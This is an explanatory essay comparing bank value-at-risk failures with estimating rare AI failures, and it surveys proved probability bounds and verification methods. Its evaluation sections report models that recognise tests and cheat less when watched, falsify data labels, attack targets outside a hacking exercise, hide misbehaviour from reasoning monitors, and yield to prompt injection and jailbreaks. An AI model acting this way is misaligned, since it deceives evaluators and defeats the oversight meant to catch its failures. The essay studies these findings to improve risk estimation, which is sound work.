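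The March proposal relies less on banks' own models in some areas and more in others. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), from the three main federal banking regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC), would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and system failures. For trading, banks would use the regulators' standard method by default. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that a bank could use its own model only with approval, and only if the model was good enough for each trading desk. Expected shortfall would replace stressed VaR, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

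However, the proposal rejects the output floor for market risk, according to Mondaq. A bank with an approved trading model could therefore halve its risk estimate and get the full reduction in required capital, until it reached another limit, such as the leverage ratio, which regulators have just lowered. Regulators expect the new rules and the stress-test changes together to reduce capital requirements modestly, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026).

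### Why regulators kept both

No major regulator has replaced risk-based rules with a leverage ratio alone, or the reverse. On the Bank of England's staff blog, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare using both to packing a coat, sunscreen and a helmet for a ski trip, since each protects against a different danger.

Each rule covers a weakness in the other. When the leverage ratio determines Bank A's requirement, its managers gain nothing by choosing a model that makes its assets look safer. Bank B's managers can't add riskier assets without adding capital, because the risk-based rule determines its requirement. The evidence is consistent with this, since the leverage ratio was the better predictor for the large banks with the most complicated models, and the risk-weighted ratio was useful for small banks with simpler assets.

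The combination still depends on where regulators set the flat limit. A limit that is too high determines every decision and discourages banks from holding safe assets, while one that is too low offers no protection when the risk estimate is badly wrong. LTCM would have passed a 3% test based on balance-sheet assets alone, since its capital at the start of 1998 was about 3.8% of the assets it held that August. A 3% limit would have required UBS to hold $1.5 billion of capital against its $50 billion of super senior CDOs, on which it wrote off $21.7 billion.

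## Why can a tail estimate fail once an AI system is in use?

Value-at-risk failed for several reasons, all of which have counterparts in AI. Banks estimated it from data on calm markets, positions that had moved independently fell together, traders reacted to one another's sales, and people who wanted a low figure could influence how their bank calculated it.

### Data from before the release

Long-Term Capital Management based its estimates on data from the years before Russia's default. Similarly, AI developers often base their estimates on conversations with an older model. OpenAI acknowledges that any release changes what people send, especially once they adapt to what the new model can do. A new tool or a world event can also change what people send.

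For common behaviours, an imperfect sample may reduce accuracy only slightly. OpenAI repeated its replay method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that outside auditors can use. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data.

Rare failures are more sensitive to such changes, because a small group of new uses can account for nearly all of them. Suppose the payment agent misdirects one domestic payment in a million. An upgrade then lets it pay foreign invoices, which become 1% of its work, and it misdirects one in 1,000 of those. The overall failure probability is now

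0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5,

or 11 times what the old invoices showed. A common fault would hardly change. If the agent were late with 10% of domestic payments and 20% of foreign ones, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 10.1%.

### Models that recognise tests

A tail estimate based on tests can fail in use because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. The model labelled almost all of the traditional test tasks as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised tests.

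Suppose a model recognises a test with probability *r* and never misbehaves when it does. Testers will then measure a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*p* instead of *p*, and the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3 ÷ [*n*(1 − *r*)]. This bound doubles if *r* is 50% and rises a thousandfold if *r* is 99.9%.

The value of *r* is hard to measure, because testers mostly rely on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But across Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour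 were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

The model may also recognise tests without mentioning it. Transformer, an AI news publication, noted that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning.

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, with similar scores on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that tests become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

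There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

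Recognizing a test can also make a model less careful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other AI models simulated the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the test exaggerated the danger. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. Testers therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests simply by raising their risk estimates.

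### Jumps between versions

A risk estimate for one version of a model can become obsolete when the next version is released. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) puts the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

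Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network had strong security controls, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

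These few runs are enough to show a large change. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence. A model that fails all 12 of its runs probably has a success rate below 22%.

Other tests found a more gradual improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, covers attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any top-tier challenges.

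The two results are compatible, because a long attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that completes each with probability 80% succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that completes each with probability 98% succeeds about 67% of the time. Testers who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no successes from the first model and could easily conclude that models were safe even as they steadily improved at the individual steps.

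An AI system's capabilities affect how much damage its failures can do. Suppose a firm assumed that its payment agent could never get into the payroll system because the version it tested always failed to. If an upgraded version can get in, it could cause much larger losses even if it misbehaves no more often than before.

Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing models with requests for help evading biological screening. With the separate safety filters off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have compensated for the early variant's failure to refuse.

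Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a simple model of sudden changes in which a quantity α varies at random. α could represent computing power or the intensity of an attack. The loss is zero while α is below a threshold and large once α crosses it, so bounding the chance of a very large loss amounts to bounding the chance of a crossing. Under further assumptions, the losses follow the heavy-tailed formula from extreme value theory. Losses recorded below the threshold would all be zero, so analysts would have no tail to fit. The model is only an illustration, and Perrier doesn't identify α or its threshold for any real system.

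### Users and attackers who adapt

An AI system's weaknesses can change the inputs it receives, much as one fund's sales in a financial crisis can change the prices another fund faces. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may put more resources into searching for harmful inputs than the developer's testers did, and that people often bypass a model's safety training shortly after release.

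Suppose one invoice in a billion has a layout that makes the payment agent send money to an account named in the small print. At a million payments a day, this should happen about once in three years. But a fraudster who discovers the layout can send 1,000 such invoices the next day, which raises that day's failure probability per invoice from 10^-9 to about 10^-3. The original estimate then fails even if it was exactly right for invoices from honest suppliers.

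An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Safety training raised the average share of attacks that failed from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would now need about 1,000 of them for an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 55 before. That is a large improvement, but sending 1,000 emails costs very little.

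Testers can account for persistent attackers by measuring a series of attempts. In another of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted their approach to its answers. The model passed only if it withheld harmful help in every attempt. Such a test estimates the risk from those attackers with that number of tries, but a more skilled attacker may still succeed more often.

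### Copies that fail together

Suppose 1,000 firms each run a copy of the payment agent, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of emptying its firm's account. On average, one firm a day loses its money.

The chance of a mass failure depends on what the copies have in common. If they fail independently, ten or more will fail on the same day about once in nine million days. If they all respond identically to the same trigger, either none fail or all 1,000 do. For cases in between, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each copy's failures comes from a cause that affects every copy at once. The middle column below sets that share at one in ten.

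| | Independent copies | One failure in ten from a shared cause | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any failure in a day | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10^-3000 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |

The independent and middle cases look almost the same on ordinary days. In the middle case, the chance of a mass failure within a year is about 3.6%, so a year's record would probably contain only scattered single failures. A regulator who multiplied the separate probabilities would put the chance of all 1,000 failing on one day at 10^-3000.

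The failures of real copies are probably partly correlated. The copies choose some of their words at random and receive different invoices from different firms, which makes their failures more independent. But they share the same weights, and a large supplier may change its invoice template for all its customers on the same morning. A faulty update can also reach every firm at once. Using models from several developers would help only if those models failed on different inputs, and separately written programs often fail on the same ones.

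Shared weights also have an advantage. If one firm reports a failure, the developer can check every copy for the same fault and correct them all. This works better when failures occur one at a time than when a particular date or a worldwide outage triggers them together.

### An estimate that becomes a target

JPMorgan's traders benefited from a new risk model that halved their reported risk. AI developers also have reason to prefer low risk estimates, because they use test results to decide whether to release a model. They sometimes also train the model on similar tests.

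Suppose the payment agent misdirects 100 payments per million and an automatic checker catches 80 of them. The developer then trains the agent until the checker catches only one per million, but the 20 errors the checker missed remain. The measured rate has fallen from 80 to 1 per million, while the true rate has fallen only from 100 to 21. The measurement was 20% too low before training and is now 95% too low. If training also taught the agent to disguise its errors, the true rate might not have fallen at all.

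The measured rate of misbehaviour can also fall because the monitor has become less effective. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a monitor that reads the reasoning caught 80% of misbehaviour in one version and 40% in the next, the measured rate would halve even if the true rate stayed the same.

Tests that the developer keeps out of training are more trustworthy. OpenAI generated half the prompts in one set of GPT-6 Astra's tests with an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates, which suggests that it had learned to resist more than familiar attacks. OpenAI also requires alignment tests before its staff can use such models internally. Six days after publishing the system card, it added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability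 across settings.

Even held-out tests lose some independence if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes them. The developers never train on the answers, but they use the test results to decide when to stop.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

AI developers can run experiments that banks can't. A bank has one record of August 1998 and can't rerun the month to see how often its portfolio would have survived. An AI developer can run the same model a million times, change one detail of the input, and look at the model's internal activations. It can also test a new model on last month's conversations before any customer uses it. For failures common enough to be counted in these tests, this should make AI estimates better than banks' VaR estimates.

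Banks have more data on large losses than AI developers do, including decades of daily prices that cover several crises. AI has almost no record of catastrophic losses, and Perrier notes that empirical data on AI risk in general is scarce. Developers can rerun the payment agent to measure how often it picks the wrong account, but not to learn how many firms would go bankrupt if it made that mistake everywhere on the same day. They may therefore know much more about the probability of a failure than about its consequences.

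### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these problems are ways for the reasoning behind an estimate to be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to include that possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Let *X* be the failure and *A* the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

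P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an analysis puts the payment agent's failure probability at 10^-9. There is a 0.1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and in that case the agent misdirects 0.1% of payments. The overall probability is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-6,

or about 1,000 times the original estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A more precise analysis that lowered the first figure to 10^-12 would leave the total at about 10^-6.

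That total is an average of two different possibilities. At a million payments a day, there is a 99.9% chance that the agent makes about one error every three years, and a 0.1% chance that it makes 1,000 a day.

An argument can be unsound because of a flaw in its theory, its model of the situation or its calculations. One of the paper's examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers thought one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they predicted.

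The formula is a basic rule of probability, so the disagreements are about the numbers to put into it. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is mistaken. If a payment would go wrong only once in a million times even when the analysis was mistaken, the second term would be 10^-9 and the total would only double. Nobody can calculate P(*X* | not *A*) from the analysis, because that probability applies only when the analysis is wrong. The best available figure may be the probability a reasonable person would have given before seeing the analysis.

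Ordinary testing can sometimes remove most of the doubt about an analysis. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the agent actually misdirects 0.1% of payments. Such an agent would have only a 0.0045% chance of getting through 10,000 independent tests without an error, so a clean result would reduce the chance that the analysis is wrong in this way to about 4.5 × 10^-8, and the second term would become negligible. But an agent that fails only when it has strong evidence that it isn't being tested would pass all 10,000 tests, so a clean result would leave the chance of that kind of failure unchanged.

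A second argument for safety also helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If both rely on the same unrepresentative invoices, that chance could still be close to 0.1%.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty of this kind makes extreme outcomes more probable than a fitted curve suggests. He was writing about global warming, but the statistical part of his argument applies generally.

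Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, but analysts must estimate its average and standard deviation from *n* observations. They must allow for the chance that the true standard deviation is larger than their estimate. Under standard prior assumptions, their forecast for the next observation follows Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

With ten observations, the chance that the next one is more than seven estimated standard deviations above the average is about 5 × 10^-5. Analysts who treated their estimate as exact would calculate it as 1.3 × 10^-12. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law for any finite number of them.

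Weitzman then combined this tail with a common assumption about welfare, that an extra dollar becomes worth more and more as people get poorer, without limit. Let *y* measure the damage on a scale where each extra unit divides people's consumption by the same factor, and let η be a positive number that represents their aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future then includes a term of the form

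∫ e^(η*y*) × *y*^(−*n*) d*y*,

where *y* runs to infinity. The exponential eventually grows faster than any power of *y* shrinks, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything it has today to make sure of a little consumption after a catastrophe. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not recommend such a sacrifice, and proposed capping the loss with a value for the survival of civilisation. His point was that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap and on other assumptions about extreme cases, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis tends to leave out.

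William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the result is no longer infinite. Nordhaus also argued that people don't act as though the second condition were true, since they accept tiny risks of extinction, such as from an asteroid impact, without spending everything they have to prevent them. Societies can also learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

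Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the *t* distribution still applies when analysts have to estimate a standard deviation from a few observations. How much its heavier tail matters depends on how large the loss can become. The payment agent's $500 account caps the loss whatever the shape of the tail. For an AI failure that could spread between companies or countries, nobody has a comparable figure to use as the integral's upper limit. Nordhaus's point about learning is also weaker if the failure happens to every copy in one day, before anyone can respond.

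## Can an upper limit on the probability of harm be proved?

A proved upper bound on the probability of harm is correct whenever its assumptions hold, whereas an upper confidence bound computed from samples can be wrong by chance. Some proved bounds hold for any shape of tail, while others depend on the structure of a neural network or on a model of its environment.

### Bounds for any shape of tail

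Markov's inequality applies to any quantity *X* that can't be negative:

P(*X* ≥ *a*) ≤ (average of *X*) ÷ *a*.

If the payment agent loses $100 a day on average, the chance that it loses $10,000 or more on a given day is at most 1%. If the chance were higher, those days alone would push the average above $100.

Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation. The chance of a loss at least *k* standard deviations worse than the average is at most

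1 ÷ (1 + *k*²).

For the 25-standard-deviation losses that Goldman Sachs reported in 2007, the limit on the daily probability is 1/626, or about once in two and a half years of trading. A normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 × 10^-138. Without further assumptions, no lower limit than 1/626 can be proved, because one possible distribution reaches it exactly. In that distribution, the result is 0.04 standard deviations better than average on 625 days out of 626 and 25 standard deviations worse than average on the remaining day.

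Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so the bound it gives is loose. It puts the 99% value-at-risk at 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. For the $100 million portfolio in the earlier example, that means about $10 million instead of $2.33 million, which a cautious bank might accept. But for a one-in-a-billion loss, the limit is about 31,600 standard deviations, or 316 times the value of the portfolio.

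Both inequalities also require the true average, and Cantelli's requires the true standard deviation, which can depend mostly on rare losses. Under the distribution that reaches the 1/626 limit, there is a 67% chance that a year of 250 trading days will pass without a loss. An analyst with data only from such a year would see the same small gain every day and calculate a standard deviation of zero.

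*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) applies a distribution-free upper limit to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index, including a fall of 13.84% in 2020. A normal distribution fitted to these returns gives a fall of more than 10% a probability of 1.5 × 10^-17. The paper's upper limit for a fall of more than 20% is 3.4 × 10^-4, or once in 11.6 years. However, the limit is calculated from a sample, so it can be too low. For falls larger than any in the data, it is at most 1/2,013, while the rule of three gives 3/2,013.

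### The worst distribution near the fitted one

Analysts can also assume that the real distribution differs from their fitted one by at most a set amount. They then calculate the highest failure probability of any distribution within that limit. Statisticians call this a distributionally robust bound.

The bound depends heavily on how the analysts measure the difference between testing and deployment. Suppose they estimate from testing that the payment agent's failure probability is 10^-9, and they allow for a shift as large as the one between two bell curves whose centres are 0.14 standard deviations apart, which is hard to see on a graph. Three standard measures give very different bounds for a shift of that size.

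| Measure of difference | Size of the shift | Highest possible failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (the largest change in any event's probability) | 0.056 | 5.6% |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | 7.9 × 10^-4 |
| χ² divergence | 0.02 | 4.5 × 10^-6 |

Even the lowest of these bounds is 4,500 times the original estimate. Better testing would barely lower the first two. If the estimate fell a thousandfold to 10^-12, the KL bound would fall only from 7.9 × 10^-4 to 5.2 × 10^-4. Almost all of that bound comes from the allowance for a shift, and the analysts have to choose the size of that allowance without data on future invoices.

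### Following every input through the network

Verification tools try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region. If they succeed, the overall probability of failure can't exceed the chance that an input falls outside that region.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which takes the range of each input and calculates the range of each value in the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. Interval propagation puts the sum between −4 and 4, but the sum equals 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The error arises because the method does not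 track that *y*₁ and *y*₂ depend on the same inputs, and such errors grow quickly in deeper networks.

Better methods track linear formulas in the original inputs instead of only ranges, so the *x*₂ terms cancel and the example comes out exactly right. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, isn't linear, so these methods enclose it between two straight lines. If the resulting bounds are too loose to settle the question, a tool can split the problem into cases, such as a neuron's input being negative or positive, and bound each case separately. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2^300 cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network.

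### Large networks or strong properties

An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. Its 2026 test problems, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), range from small control systems to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Other researchers have tried to prove properties of language models. The properties are much weaker for the largest networks than for smaller ones.

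| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets stated rules over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
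| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one pixel and all of them |
| GPT-2, two sizes | 124 million and 355 million | Internal attention patterns survive tiny changes to the input |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | A reconstructed copy stays close to the original on sampled prompts |

It is difficult to prove that a classifier withstands even small image changes. One classifier in the competition's source material labels 83.5% of test images correctly. The leading tool could prove that 66% of the images would keep their correct label if no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, after 1,000 seconds on each image.

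The tools can also be wrong. In the competition's main track, the winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers, and an unfinished tool gave 955. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that facts about GPT-2, such as which word an attention head gives the most weight, stay true under small changes to the numbers that represent each token. These changes were mostly 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. For the larger GPT-2 model, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in up to 91%. Results for the whole network also rely partly on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated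 by sampling.

*BlockCert* (2025) analyzes a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its computer-checked theorem shows how errors in the blocks of a copy of the model add up, provided no block magnifies errors beyond a set amount. But the paper assumes, and does not prove, that real models meet this condition. It also measures the blocks' errors on sampled prompts and claims no guarantee for all inputs.

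None of these results gives a useful upper limit on the probability that a chatbot will cause harm. If a proof covers only changes smaller than one word, it in effect covers a single prompt, and there are far too many prompts to produce a proof for each.

Even for one prompt, it is easier to prove that the risk is high than that it is low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities, which gives a proved lower bound. Every continuation of a harmful opening counts as harmful, so a short opening can add a lot to the total. To prove an upper bound the same way, testers would have to add up the probabilities of harmless answers. They would have to count complete answers, because a harmless opening can still lead to a harmful ending, and a complete answer can have a tiny probability. A 200-token answer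 in which each token had a 50% probability would have a probability of about 6 × 10^-61. The paper therefore takes its upper bound from sampling.

### Adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it doesn't look inside them. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) credits the method to a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen and others. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and uses the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least *q*, above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

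*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and *q* = 99%, *R* is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical image, that is less than one brightness level each.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. It means that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. Because testers have to estimate *q* by sampling, the certificate is another form of upper confidence bound.

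Text is harder because nobody can add a small amount of bell-curve noise to a word, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests of two kinds of attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper's replacement certificate more realistically allows attacks a small chance of still succeeding, but that chance is estimated from known attacks, and a new one could succeed more often.

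### Shorter proofs give weaker bounds

Interval methods use a network's weights but not an understanding of what the network has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's algorithm makes it easier to prove things about the network. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

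There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer could try them all. This proves the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. The models give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Using part of this explanation, the researchers proved that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. The shorter proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, but it guarantees a lower accuracy, 95.3%.

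This guarantee means the failure rate is at most 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. Even shorter proofs, which took about 2^21 operations, used more of the explanation. The highest success rate they guaranteed was about 70%, and some guaranteed less than 30%.

The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. These look like small random errors and mostly cancel in practice, but anyone writing a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show otherwise. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why the errors cancel, and they suggest settling for arguments about the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, has since pursued a similar approach that makes estimates from a model's internals.

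Later work has extended compact proofs to networks that do modular addition and related algebra. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models is that people have had to write them by hand.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Even a perfect proof about a network doesn't establish how its actions will affect the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a bound on the probability of harm for when the right theory of the world is unknown. Their method considers a set of theories and assumes that one of them is right. If it blocks every action whose probability of harm is above a chosen limit under at least one theory, the true probability of harm from any allowed action can't exceed that limit. To keep absurd theories from determining which actions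 are blocked, the method can ignore theories that fit the data badly.

Suppose the agent is about to pay an invoice, and three theories started out equally likely.

| Theory | Probability after seeing the data | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is ordinary | 90% | 10^-6 |
| Its layout confuses the agent | 8% | 10^-3 |
| Criminals control the supplier's email | 2% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 1%. To get a bound, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and those above it. Their theorem says that if

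α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the theories they keep is never below the true risk, however long the system runs. For 95% confidence here, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. All three theories stay in, so the bound is 50%. Raising α to 0.05 removes the third theory and cuts the bound to 0.1%, but the confidence falls to about 85%.

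This version allows the data to change over time and depend on earlier events. A simpler version multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted harm and uses the theory with the highest product. The simpler version requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and it holds only after a sufficient but unspecified amount of data.

Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list, with a prior probability above zero, and that the list is countable. They also assume exact Bayesian calculations, which are far from feasible for any realistic set of theories. If the true theory is missing, the data will tend to favour the theories closest to it in KL divergence, which can still be badly wrong about rare events.

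Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout depended on ten known features and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The game lasted up to 25 turns, but ended early if a payout above a threshold made a machine explode. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk was too high.

With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near one, it allowed many explosions. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk across all the theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem's guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. The experiment therefore supports the inequality but doesn't show that the bound is useful,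 and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others, sets out a broader programme with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and should overestimate the danger where details are uncertain. A safety specification defines what must not happen. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be a full proof or a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

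In the earlier example of the six-digit payment code, the specification required that money not reach the wrong party, and the world model assumed that only the true payee had the code. The proof stayed valid even when a fraudster made that assumption false.

The main objection to trying to prove an upper limit on the probability of harm is that proofs are about symbols, and the real world rarely fits them neatly. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, software couldn't collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, since biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

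Steve Omohundro, who has worked on provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics covers everyday events and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. He also argued that nobody needs to verify an arbitrary system, because people can design systems to be easy to verify. He wants software, cryptography and hardware that stay secure against a stated class of attackers, whatever an AI tries, which is a narrower aim than proving that an AI is safe.

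Another commenter accepted that people might prove a program secure against attack, but did not accept that they could prove it harmless to everything else. The program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* suggests replacing the neural network with code that can be proved correct. His group extracted the algorithm that a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research priorities, but notes that it may work for only part of what a model knows. For example, a physicist could write a program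 to steer a rocket, but she couldn't write one that captures how she recognises her mother.

### When proofs become cheap

Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI would soon make proofs quick and inexpensive to produce. An untrusted AI could then supply a design and a proof that it is safe, and a simple, trusted program could check the proof. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they had also improved verification tools. Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by AI, came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164.

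This removes much of the labour that held back compact proofs, but even a better prover can't find a short proof of safety for a network that has none. Designing systems with short proofs in mind avoids this problem, but today's language models weren't designed that way.

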